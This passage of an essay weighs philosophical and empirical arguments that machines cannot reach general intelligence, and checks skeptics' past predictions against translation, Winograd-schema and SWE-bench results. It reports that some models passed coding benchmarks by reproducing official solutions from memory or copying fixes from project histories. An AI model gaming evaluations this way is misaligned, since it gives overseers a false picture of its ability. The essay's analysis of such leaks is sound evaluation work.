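One of Dreyfus's examples is a chair. Chairs come in many shapes, but people can sit on all of them. To understand sitting, we have to know how human bodies bend and that standing makes them tired. Dreyfus thought we have this knowledge because we have bodies, and that we don't keep it as a list of facts. He also thought rules could never be enough, because we need further rules to apply them. "Stop at red lights" doesn't hold when a police officer waves the traffic on, and any rule about police officers will have exceptions too.

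Daniel Dennett later imagined a robot with this problem. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a bomb, and it must work out the consequences of pulling the wagon out. It has just proved that this won't change the color of the walls, and is starting a proof about how the wagon's wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The designers build another robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem.

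Trained networks avoid most of these criticisms. Nobody writes rules for recognizing chairs, and training adjusts a network so that irrelevant details have little effect on its output, so it doesn't have to check facts one by one for relevance. The computer running the network still follows exact rules, but they are rules of arithmetic rather than rules about chairs. Dreyfus himself made a similar distinction when he pointed out that the planets obey equations without solving them.

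When Dreyfus republished the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he added an objection to neural networks. A network will generalize as we do only if it treats the same things as similar, and he thought this requires needs, emotions and a body like ours. He told a story, perhaps only a legend, about a network that was trained to pick out photographs with tanks in them but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. BERT provided a real example of the same failure when it did well on a reasoning test by relying on a few telltale words.

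But a network's examples come mostly from people, who have bodies. The sentences about chairs were written by people who know what it is like to sit down when tired, and the photographs were labeled by people who share our sense of which things are alike. So a network can learn a good deal of what our bodies have taught us without having a body itself.

Douglas Lenat, who spent decades entering common-sense facts into a program called Cyc, thought that the case of a woman named Madeleine supported the view that intelligence doesn't need a body. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described how Madeleine, who was blind from birth and couldn't use her hands, learned about the world largely from books read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, a body with a front and a back, and a life among other people. Her case therefore can't show that someone could manage with no body at all,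 but it does show how much of a normal body's activity a person can do without. That makes it harder to say which part of that activity a machine would need.

If intelligence does need a body, engineers can build one. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are skeptical about AGI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), but they accept that a four-legged robot can learn a fast, steady gait from the forces on its legs. The AAAI's panel found "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that match people. Such robots wouldn't satisfy Dreyfus, who thought that hunger and the risk of injury matter too, but it isn't obvious that a machine must feel hunger to understand restaurants.

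People are the only example of general intelligence we have. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points out that we therefore have to separate what any general intelligence would need from what ours happens to have. Bakshi draws on a theory that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, which may be why we talk about grasping an idea. Even if the theory is right about people, there could be other ways to arrive at the same concepts.

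### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The computer scientist Peter Denning has revived the argument from skill in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). He argues that human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, which we have but can't put into words, and that machines can never have it. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of the book, lists five kinds:

- common sense
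- our everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- skilled performance
- social and historical culture

Denning calls the barrier the representation problem. A computer can work only with data and instructions in a physical form that it can process. We don't know how to put tacit knowledge into such a form, so we can't give it to a computer. As evidence he cites Cyc, which had 25 million entries after forty years but still didn't have enough common sense to turn expert systems into real experts. His other main example is a virtuoso violinist, who can play beautifully but can't tell a beginner how to do it.

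But "encode" has two meanings. It can mean writing knowledge down as statements, which Lenat's team tried to do and the violinist can't do. It can also mean storing knowledge in some physical form, whether or not anyone can read it. Unless her skill is immaterial, the violinist has already stored it in this second sense, somewhere in her brain and body. Denning himself says that tacit knowledge is embodied. So the violinist's inability to put her skill into words doesn't show that no physical system could hold it.

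The violinist can't tell her students how to play any more than she can tell a machine, so they learn by listening, copying and practicing. Computers can also learn from examples. We recognize our friends' faces without being able to say how, and programs learned to recognize faces from photographs without anyone first working out the rules. Native speakers of English say "a lovely old wooden table" and not "a wooden old lovely table", though few of them could state the rule. Chatbots get the order right too.

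Denning concedes that neural networks develop their own tacit knowledge, which people can't understand. "We are aliens across an uncrossable divide," he writes. But if a computer can hold knowledge that nobody can state, the representation problem isn't what stops it from holding human tacit knowledge. He needs another reason why a machine can't learn what we know, or learn something different that works just as well.

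Researchers have tested language models on one kind of knowledge on his list, how to deal with other people. Bakshi reports that GPT-4 models did as well as people or better on most of the tasks in a set about what others believe and intend. They did worse at spotting a faux pas, which researchers later attributed to the models being too cautious about committing to an answer. In another study, models did much worse when the researchers reworded the questions. These are old models, and the results don't settle how robust their abilities were. But a system with no access to tacit social knowledge shouldn't have done well on the tasks unless it could rely on superficial clues.

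Denning predicts that larger language models will never produce thought "indistinguishable from human thought", as the Turing test requires. The robotics group at Brown University grants that, by many measures, language models have already passed the test. Denning could ask for longer and more searching conversations, in which a machine might misjudge when to be tactful or miss that someone is teasing.

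Denning's case is probably strongest for skilled movement. People have written an enormous amount of text, but nobody has recorded the pressure of violinists' fingers on a similar scale. This shortage of recordings is a practical problem, though, and AGI only has to do intellectual tasks. Denning adds that a robot couldn't grasp how the violinist feels when she plays, or how the audience feels when it listens. Even if he is right, an audience might still enjoy a robot's performance.

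### An engine block and a coconut

Roli and colleagues argue that however much a machine knows, it can't discover anything really new. They start from the uses of ordinary objects. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but you can also open a paint can with it, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, and you can crack coconuts on its corners. Their argument runs:

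1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. One use doesn't follow logically from another, so knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that it opens coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only combine the objects, properties and rules that its designers have defined, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So an algorithm can't find a really new use for anything.
5. General intelligence requires finding new uses, so no algorithm will have it.

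Roli and colleagues state the resulting prediction without qualification: "Algorithms cannot jury-rig." In their example, a robot has to open a coconut with only an engine block. The robot moves at random and may discover, by bumping into the block, that it is hard and sharp. But it can't know that these properties matter and that the block's ability to slide left doesn't. If the robot needs several such discoveries, it can't tell whether it is getting closer until the coconut breaks, so they think it can succeed only by luck.

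A robot that ignorant would struggle, and so would a person who had never seen anything break. But a robot controlled by a language model could start with the knowledge that hard edges crack brittle things. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could then work out what to do. They say this wouldn't count as discovering a new use, because the possibility was already implicit in what the program had been given. By that standard, people rarely discover new uses either. A castaway who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on what he knows about hard edges.

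The machine doesn't need a list of uses, either. Nobody can list all the stories that people might write in English, but each is a string of letters, and a program can produce any string of letters. Similarly, anything a robot does with an engine block is a series of motor movements. Once the designers have chosen the motors, they don't have to think of the uses. Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together only in certain ways until someone brings adhesive tape and a cutter, but a robot can hold a cutter too.

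The remaining difficulty is finding a useful series of movements among so many useless ones. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a 2022 review, proposes a design for robots that would learn which actions produce which sensations, and use that knowledge to work out what an unfamiliar object is good for. This is only a proposal, but it assumes that a machine could learn from experience to imagine new uses for objects.

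Roli and colleagues give another example that is easier to test, a number puzzle that seems to call for algebra but is solved by counting the closed loops in the digits. In a puzzle of this kind, 88 might give 4, 69 give 2 and 17 give 0. They think solving it takes a change of perspective that algorithms can't make. This puzzle may be in chatbots' training data, so a fair test would use a new one that depended on some other unexpected feature. The testers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as new, or critics could say that any success had been "implicit" all along.

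The prediction is less secure than it sounds. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observing it. They call it "quite serious" and admit that, if it is right, their argument "may be of no practical importance". They answer that their theory explains more about living things, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This may make the theory good biology, but it doesn't show what the algorithm would get wrong.

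They also compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem, saying that any model of an organism will miss some of its behavior, though we can always extend the model to include what it missed. They add that true statements that number theory cannot prove are extremely rare in practice. If the behavior that algorithms miss is as rare, a machine that falls short of people in principle could still match them almost all the time.

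### Wanting something

According to Roli and colleagues, algorithms can't improvise because they don't want anything. They trace wanting to the way living things make themselves. A cell's chemistry produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the regulated fluid inside the cell. To regulate that fluid, the cell needs a membrane and proteins that carry substances across it, which it also has to make. Biologists call such a system autopoietic, or self-making, and it dies if it stops maintaining itself.

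*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that this gives every organism, even a bacterium, the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to it. A program has no such goal. You can store it, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it runs, and any purpose it has comes from the people who build or use it.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use the same idea to explain how organisms avoid the fate of Dennett's robots. The world has an unlimited number of features, and which of them matter depends on the organism. For example, a paramecium has to drill its way through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices that water is sticky. They argue that nothing can be relevant to you if nothing is good or bad for you. On their view, algorithms don't encounter the problem of relevance, because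 they operate in a "small world" in which someone else has already defined every problem.

Jaeger accepts that machines outdo people at well-defined tasks, such as chess, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs. His argument leads him to expect people to do better when a task requires choosing one's own goals, using common sense, coping with ambiguous or misleading information, or looking at a problem in a new way.

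Most of these are things that people do for each other. A lawyer can find the one clause in a contract that matters to her client without caring about the deal, because the client's goals determine what is relevant. Jaeger might say that she can do this only because she has goals of her own, such as keeping her job. That could be how people acquire the ability, but a chatbot can often find the clause too, and it has no job to keep. Anyone who thinks the chatbot will fail at harder cases needs to explain why someone else's goals are enough for the easy ones.

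Choosing what to want is different, because a machine with no goals of its own can't do it, however capable it is. But AGI only has to learn intellectual tasks, and deciding what to want out of life doesn't seem to be one of them. Most people who hope to use AGI would prefer to decide that for themselves.

It also isn't clear why the origin of a goal should affect how well anyone pursues it. Evolution gave us hunger, and nobody chooses to feel it. Jaeger would answer that hunger is still part of how an animal keeps itself alive, while engineers decide what counts as success for a network. But if a machine worked on a locked box as persistently and cleverly as a hungry crow, it would open the same boxes.

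Roli and colleagues also argue that AI systems aren't agents because inputs entirely determine what such a system does, so nothing in its behavior comes from its own history. A commenter on *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a forum post, replies that a language model's weights are such a history, since they record what it learned in training. This seems right, because two networks with different training will respond differently to the same question. Roli and colleagues could point out that a network doesn't build or repair itself, but they would then have to explain why a system that answers questions needs to.

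### The man in the room

Many people who accept that a machine could do all this still feel that it wouldn't understand what it was doing. Searle (1980) gives the best-known argument for this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Anyone who understands the story knows that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this is never stated.

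Searle asks us to imagine the following:

1. He is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes.
3. He follows the rules and hands characters back.
4. He doesn't know it, but the people outside call the first batch a script (background information about restaurants, for instance), the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the rules a program.
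5. He and the programmers get so good at this that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

The man does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he understands nothing. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

At Berkeley, Searle heard the reply that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand the stories. Some critics say the man would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are nothing alike, because the English system knows that "hamburger"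 refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

Searle is right that his critics can't cite the good answers as proof of understanding, since the dispute is about whether good answers prove it. But his own inference from the man's ignorance is also open to doubt. Part of your brain compares the images from your two eyes to work out how far away things are, even if you know no geometry, so a person's ignorance doesn't settle what the systems inside him can do. Our intuitions about the man are also hard to trust. A language model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, does roughly two arithmetical operations per weight to produce each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, the man would need about 11,000 years to produce each one.

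Others replied that the computer should go inside a robot, with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle thought this gave up the claim that a program is enough. He also imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese from it. Defenders of the systems reply will again say that the whole system understands Chinese, even though he doesn't.

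Whoever is right, Searle's argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything, because he assumes from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He isn't predicting that anyone will write such a program, but a story in which the program works can't show that it would fail. Bender and Koller, by contrast, do predict a failure, since their octopus can't reply convincingly when the bear arrives.

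### Consciousness and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our being alive. He rejects the assumption that the right computation is enough to make something conscious. Brains have electric fields that vary smoothly, chemicals that drift between cells, and processes that depend on exact timing, whereas in Turing's theory of computation only the order of the steps matters. A digital computer can approximate some of these features but generally can't reproduce them exactly. Other biological processes, such as metabolism, depend on particular materials, so simulating them doesn't reproduce them.

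Defenders of this view often say that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator does give you the sum. Consciousness might be like the hurricane, but if we judge intelligence by performance, it is more like the calculator, because a simulated chess player can beat you at chess.

Seth agrees that intelligence and consciousness are distinct, and thinks a system could in principle have either without the other. But he suggests that consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. A skeptic could turn this into an argument against AGI by naming a task that requires consciousness and explaining why it does.

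### Would an artificial organism do?

None of these writers has to hold that an intelligent thing must have been born. Searle even says that "only a machine could think", because he counts brains as machines. He would accept that an artificial brain could think if it had the same causal powers as ours, meaning whatever about neurons produces understanding. Seth doesn't rule out a conscious artifact, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, a machine might have them without being alive.

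Roli and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems that run algorithms and are open to robots that engineers make from living cells. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory. He thinks it would need materials far more flexible than today's, and a design in which the software builds its own hardware, as genes help build the proteins that read them. He doesn't expect this soon, if it is possible at all.

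So even if they are right, it follows at most that AGI won't run on the kind of computer we have now. Jaeger can still say that no machine will have general intelligence, because he defines a machine as a mechanism whose purpose comes from someone else, and an artificial organism would have its own purpose. Lucas similarly protected his conclusion by refusing to call an artificial mind a machine. But if biologists grew something in a tank that could learn law and chemistry, most people would think that AGI had arrived, or at least something just as important.

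A system that really chose its own goals might not be much use to people, since it could be capable of doing a lawyer's work but not want to. Roli and colleagues warn that such a system wouldn't share our goals and that people might be unable to control it.

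## Have the limits that skeptics named held?

Anyone who names a task that machines will fail at makes a prediction that others can check. Some skeptics did this long enough ago that we know how their predictions turned out. The most useful predictions came with an explanation of why machines would fail, so when a machine succeeds, we also learn something about the explanation.

### The box in the pen

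In 1952 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person working full-time on machine translation, according to *Machine Translation* (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, 2024). By 1958 there were about 250, and he had come to think their goal was unrealistic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagines a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

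A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen, and any reader sees at once that John's box is in the playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out, except by some arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example. Readers can tell because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which the computer doesn't know.

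Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know things that the text leaves out. When his colleagues proposed giving the machine this knowledge, he said that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. If you know that there are eight chairs in a room, you also know that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

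His example stayed hard for about sixty years. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested translation programs on ambiguities that take common sense to resolve. The programs' accuracy was at most 60.1%, and they did much worse on a measure of consistency.

In 2024 a professional translator tried Bar-Hillel's own sentence on three programs. *You, human* (Farrell 2024) reports that Google Translate and DeepL both correctly rendered "pen" in Italian as *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen, while GPT-4 chose *penna*, the writing tool. So at least two programs did what Bar-Hillel said no imaginable program could do. But one sentence proves little, particularly a famous one that may be in the training data. Bar-Hillel supplied the material for a better test. In "The pen was in the inkstand" the pen is a writing tool, while in "The inkstand was in the pen" it must be an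 enclosure. A program that notices only which words occur together will treat both sentences alike.

Translation systems had mixed results on other sentences of this kind. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, a collection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, includes "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." French uses one verb for a person who stops work and another for a device that stops functioning. Google Translate and DeepL chose the correct verb, but ChatGPT chose the one for devices. A later study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), found that most of the GPT models it tested handled pronouns and ambiguous words better when prompted to reason first. That fits Bar-Hillel's idea that translation requires inference, but not his belief that machines couldn't perform it.

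Farrell still thinks Bar-Hillel was right. He says machines have only the surrounding words to work with, while people know the wider situation. His example is *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, which Italian cinemas showed as *Brian di Nazareth*. GPT-4 repeatedly failed to turn the Italian title back into the English one. The example is weak because it depends on a single fact about a film. A translator who didn't know the film would have to look it up, as Farrell says good translators always do with titles, and a program with a search engine could do the same.

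Dreyfus argued that translation requires a human way of grasping a whole situation at once. Centrone and colleagues describe how translation programs improved, using this example: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A program with hand-written rules may well interpret "duck" as a bird the woman owns. A program that has counted how words go together in a large collection of translations can learn that a nearby "football" makes ducking more likely. A language model goes further and weighs each word in the passage against the others. Centrone and colleagues conclude that the success of language models at translation counts against Dreyfus, at least from "a purely behaviourist perspective", which is the perspective we need for AGI.

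Bar-Hillel was probably right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, or a substitute for it. He was wrong to suppose that someone would have to write the encyclopedia. Engineers trained programs on so much text that they picked up a good deal of the knowledge in it. His more modest point has lasted better. He admitted that a whole article might contain no sentence like his, but said that a person has to check the translation as long as such sentences sometimes occur. ChatGPT's mistake with the broken mechanic is a good reason to keep checking.

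### Chess and poetry

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program that only played chess would never be able to beat everyone. He thought any program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis quotes the prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

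Hofstadter predicted that nobody could build a chess champion without building a mind, not that machines would fail at chess. Deep Blue showed that he was wrong. It could choose extraordinarily good moves, but it couldn't explain what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. Davis already thought that events had disproved the prediction when he wrote his review, after Kasparov had won a match against Deep Blue but before he lost one.

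Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right about something deeper. In his view, Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out what kind of opponent he had, which Deep Blue could not do. Davis added that this ability to abstract would still matter even if a later program won without it, as Deep Blue soon did. So he was wise not to rest his claim on chess, but then we need some other task to test whether machines have acquired the ability or can do without it.

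In the review, Davis also compares two works by the computer scientist Eugene Charniak, a 1974 thesis on how children understand stories and a 1993 book on finding statistical patterns in huge collections of text. He admired the book but found it intellectually conservative, and he expected the thesis to have more influence in the long run. This looks like a mistake now that language models learn from such patterns. The mistake is understandable, since the thesis addressed the more interesting question.

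In a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter said he had changed his mind about AI. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), a forum post, reproduces much of the interview. He had learned about computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he thought it would take hundreds of years to make such rigid things behave anything like a mind. Then programs began to win at chess and Go, to translate, and to write poetry. He said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and the speed of the change frightened him.

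He gave up a forecast and the picture of the mind that supported it, but he had never thought machine intelligence impossible in principle. He told Kim that the mind might be less "impenetrably complex" than he had imagined. He was especially surprised that a network whose signals travel in only one direction could produce what looks like deep thinking. A commenter on the post pointed out that a language model does have a loop, because it takes each word it has written as input before it chooses the next.

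The podcast's own transcript, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, has another part of his reasoning. He rejects the view that everything a chatbot writes is meaningless. In the 1960s he wrote a program that put random words into grammatical sentences, and he concluded that its words meant nothing because they didn't track anything in the world. The words of present systems, he says, mostly do track things, though he had just seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd. (If *n* is 1, the number is 4.)

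Hofstadter changed his mind when the evidence went against him, as a skeptic should. But his new opinion isn't much of a guide to what comes next, because having been wrong by centuries before doesn't make him accurate now. He said that part of him expected machines to eclipse us in five years, part of him in twenty, and part of him had no idea.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that would be harder to pass by trickery than Turing's. In one of its questions, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it's too big", and the program has to say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if we change "big" to "small". Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had published an example in 1972.

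The pairs are designed to defeat shortcuts. A program sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" will be right half the time. The designers also excluded questions that word associations would give away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is unsuitable because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar overtaking a school bus because it was going so fast is also unsuitable, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

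In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern concluded that a machine could not do better than guessing unless it worked out what was going on. They predicted that a large collection of English text "would likely not help much". Their reason was that the task requires background knowledge that isn't in the words of the sentence, and that using this knowledge is what we call thinking.

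At first they seemed to be right. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58%, too low to win a prize, according to the challenge's website, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Guessing would have scored about 50%, and people should score close to 100%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives later results on a standard set of 273 questions. One language model scored 72.5% in May 2019, and another scored 90.1% that November. Both had learned from large collections of English text, with some further training on similar problems.

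Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus helped write that paper, but they don't think the programs acquired common sense. They now say that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for testing common-sense reasoning, "let alone" intelligence. Other people had given the same warning before any program succeeded, which makes it look less like an excuse. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that very smart engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow kind of puzzle without making progress on the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the puzzles, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the program that scored 72.5%.

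Still, part of the original argument must be wrong. Perhaps the programs did work out why trophies don't fit into suitcases, in which case training on text can produce some common sense. Or perhaps they used statistical clues that the designers had missed, and the test never required thinking. Either way, a large collection of text helped a great deal.

Kocijan and colleagues lean toward the second account, and they have some evidence for it. The designers had assumed that it would be easy to tell whether a question was free of clues, but even defining this proved hard, because a clue may be present in one collection of text and absent from another. In 2013 Charles Ortiz suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers. Today's chatbots readily explain why a trophy doesn't fit, so a skeptic using this test must now find fault with the explanations.

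### Leaked answers and faulty tests

In their October essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems researchers use to compare AI systems, often measure something other than ability. This is their reply to everyone who cites rising test scores against them.

The skeptics' main complaint is that test answers leak into training data. Companies train language models on much of the public internet, where many benchmarks and their solutions are posted. One team hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess the missing option. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such leaks.

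Companies can also choose which results to show. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. AI systems used as judges tend to favor long answers, citations and neat formatting, whether or not the content is correct. Landgrebe and Smith connect all this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

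Their most detailed example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A program passes if its repair satisfies the project's own tests. The best systems were scoring near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop using the subset. Some models could reproduce the official solutions from memory. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

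Leaked answers raise a machine's score, but tests that reject correct repairs lower it, and many of the 138 problems had tests like that. So the audit shows that the 80% figure was unreliable, but not that the true score was lower.

Landgrebe and Smith say that bad benchmarks don't prove them right, because a faulty test can't show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent. They conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but provide no evidence that it is impossible.

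### From 23% to 80%

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on Verified. They grant that harder tasks explain some of the gap, but attribute much of the rest to private code that the models could not have seen in training.

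OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, makes that comparison look much less impressive. SWE-bench Pro includes both public and private code, and OpenAI reports a starting score of 23.3% on the 731 public tasks. The figure in Landgrebe and Smith's essay therefore seems to come from the public part, where leaks are possible. The score on those tasks rose to 80.3% within eight months. Landgrebe and Smith's essay appeared in October and mentions only the earlier score.

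But OpenAI published the higher score in order to withdraw its recommendation of the test. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running its tests and reading the code, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 of the tasks broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken. Some of the tasks' tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others were so weak that an unfinished repair could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

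Others have checked parts of this. A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports auditing the whole set and finding 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because a test required the exact name the original programmer had chosen. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety, reports that the group reproduced OpenAI's reported score for its model GPT-5.4. So the scores are probably genuine, even if it is unclear what they measure.

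We can work out how much the broken tasks could have distorted the result. Suppose that 30% are broken and the other 70% are sound:

| | Score on all tasks | Share of sound tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 23.3% | At most 33% (23.3 ÷ 70) |
| Eight months later | 80.3% | At least 72% (50.3 ÷ 70) |

The share of sound tasks solved rose from 33% to 72% if we assume that the early models failed every broken task and the later ones passed every broken task. These assumptions are as unfavorable to the later models as possible, so broken tasks can't explain the rise.

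Leaks might explain part of the rise. Roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, so the later models, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would account for some of these passes. But where a test demanded a detail that nobody could have inferred, a pass suggests that the model had seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. Nobody has published a figure for how much of the rise is due to copying, so although it is reasonable to believe that the models improved a lot, we can't say precisely how much.

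Landgrebe and Smith also say that code written by AI systems contains many errors, ignores how the rest of the software fits together and has contributed to outages, such as Amazon's in March 2026. In a footnote they add that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. That is a large concession from people who think machines can't cope with new situations, since most companies also require careful review of code that people write.

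### Faults that may or may not last

Marcus's simpler argument is that the systems still "do stupid things all the time". In the October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he described models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and produced wiring diagrams that might kill someone. He also predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users found it so at launch. Brockman, who is far more optimistic, accepts that current models fail at some very basic tasks.

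Faults like these are good evidence about the models that have them. Marcus thinks they all happen because systems of this kind go wrong when given something unlike their training data, a weakness he says he pointed out in 1998. If he is right, similar faults will appear elsewhere after the elephants are fixed. To test this, someone would have to say in advance which tasks are unlike the training data and then see whether machines do worse on them. Otherwise we can call a task unfamiliar if the machine fails it and familiar if it passes.

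In 2025, a pseudonymous blogger who had chosen his tests in advance asked chatbots to list the Super Bowls in which the winning score was a prime number. They all failed, although each could list the scores and the primes separately. He explained that people seldom write about football and prime numbers together, and that a machine limited to matching patterns couldn't think about both at once. He also asked image generators for a third-quarter moon, which is half lit, and they drew full moons or crescents.

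Twilight Patriot's *Can Machines Think Redux*, published eleven months later, reported that image generators usually still failed the moon test but chatbots now usually passed the Super Bowl test, by writing a short program to sort through the scores. He doesn't count this as thinking, because a person with the list wouldn't need a program. But he had said that chatbots couldn't bring football and prime numbers together, and writing a program that checks football scores for primes does that. He had also said beforehand that machines might beat some of his tests, and that the tests mattered because they revealed a deep deficiency. If a failure reveals the deficiency and a pass doesn't count against it, the tests only illustrate his view.

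The same blogger mentions LeCun's opinion that even the best of these models are less intelligent than a housecat. The results in this section hardly bear on that opinion. A cat can judge whether it will reach the top of a wardrobe, and asking a chatbot to translate sentences or repair software doesn't test for that kind of intelligence. LeCun's complaint is about language models, so he could be right about them even if someone builds an AGI by another method, which he has been trying to make possible.

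Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim that no machine can have practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how that guides most of what we do, because nobody could ever supply the training data. The word "ever" is hard to justify, since a robot produces its own data whenever it moves and senses what happens.

Tim Dettmers predicts that AGI will not happen because of the limits of computer hardware, an argument that test scores can't directly refute either. If chips soon stop improving, a method that needs ever more computing power will become too expensive. But engineers might get more out of the chips they have, or find a method that needs fewer of them. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that there is room for this. A limit on what people can afford would be a reason to expect a long delay, or perhaps no AGI at all, but it wouldn't make AGI impossible in principle.

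### What the results can refute

The skeptical claims that have held up worst are those that said a particular method could never produce a particular result. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could choose the right meaning of "pen", and Levesque and colleagues thought that a mass of text wouldn't help a machine work out what "it" refers to in the sentence about the trophy. Anyone who still believes that learning from text gives a machine no useful grasp of ordinary situations has to explain these successes, and it isn't enough to say that ordinary situations never needed intelligence.

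We should be careful about generalizing from a few famous mistakes, because people repeat the predictions that went spectacularly wrong and forget the cautious skeptics who were right. Hofstadter was wrong about chess in 1979, but he was right in 2011 when he said that a program could solve Winograd schemas without settling what understanding is. Simon, an optimist about machine intelligence, wrongly predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

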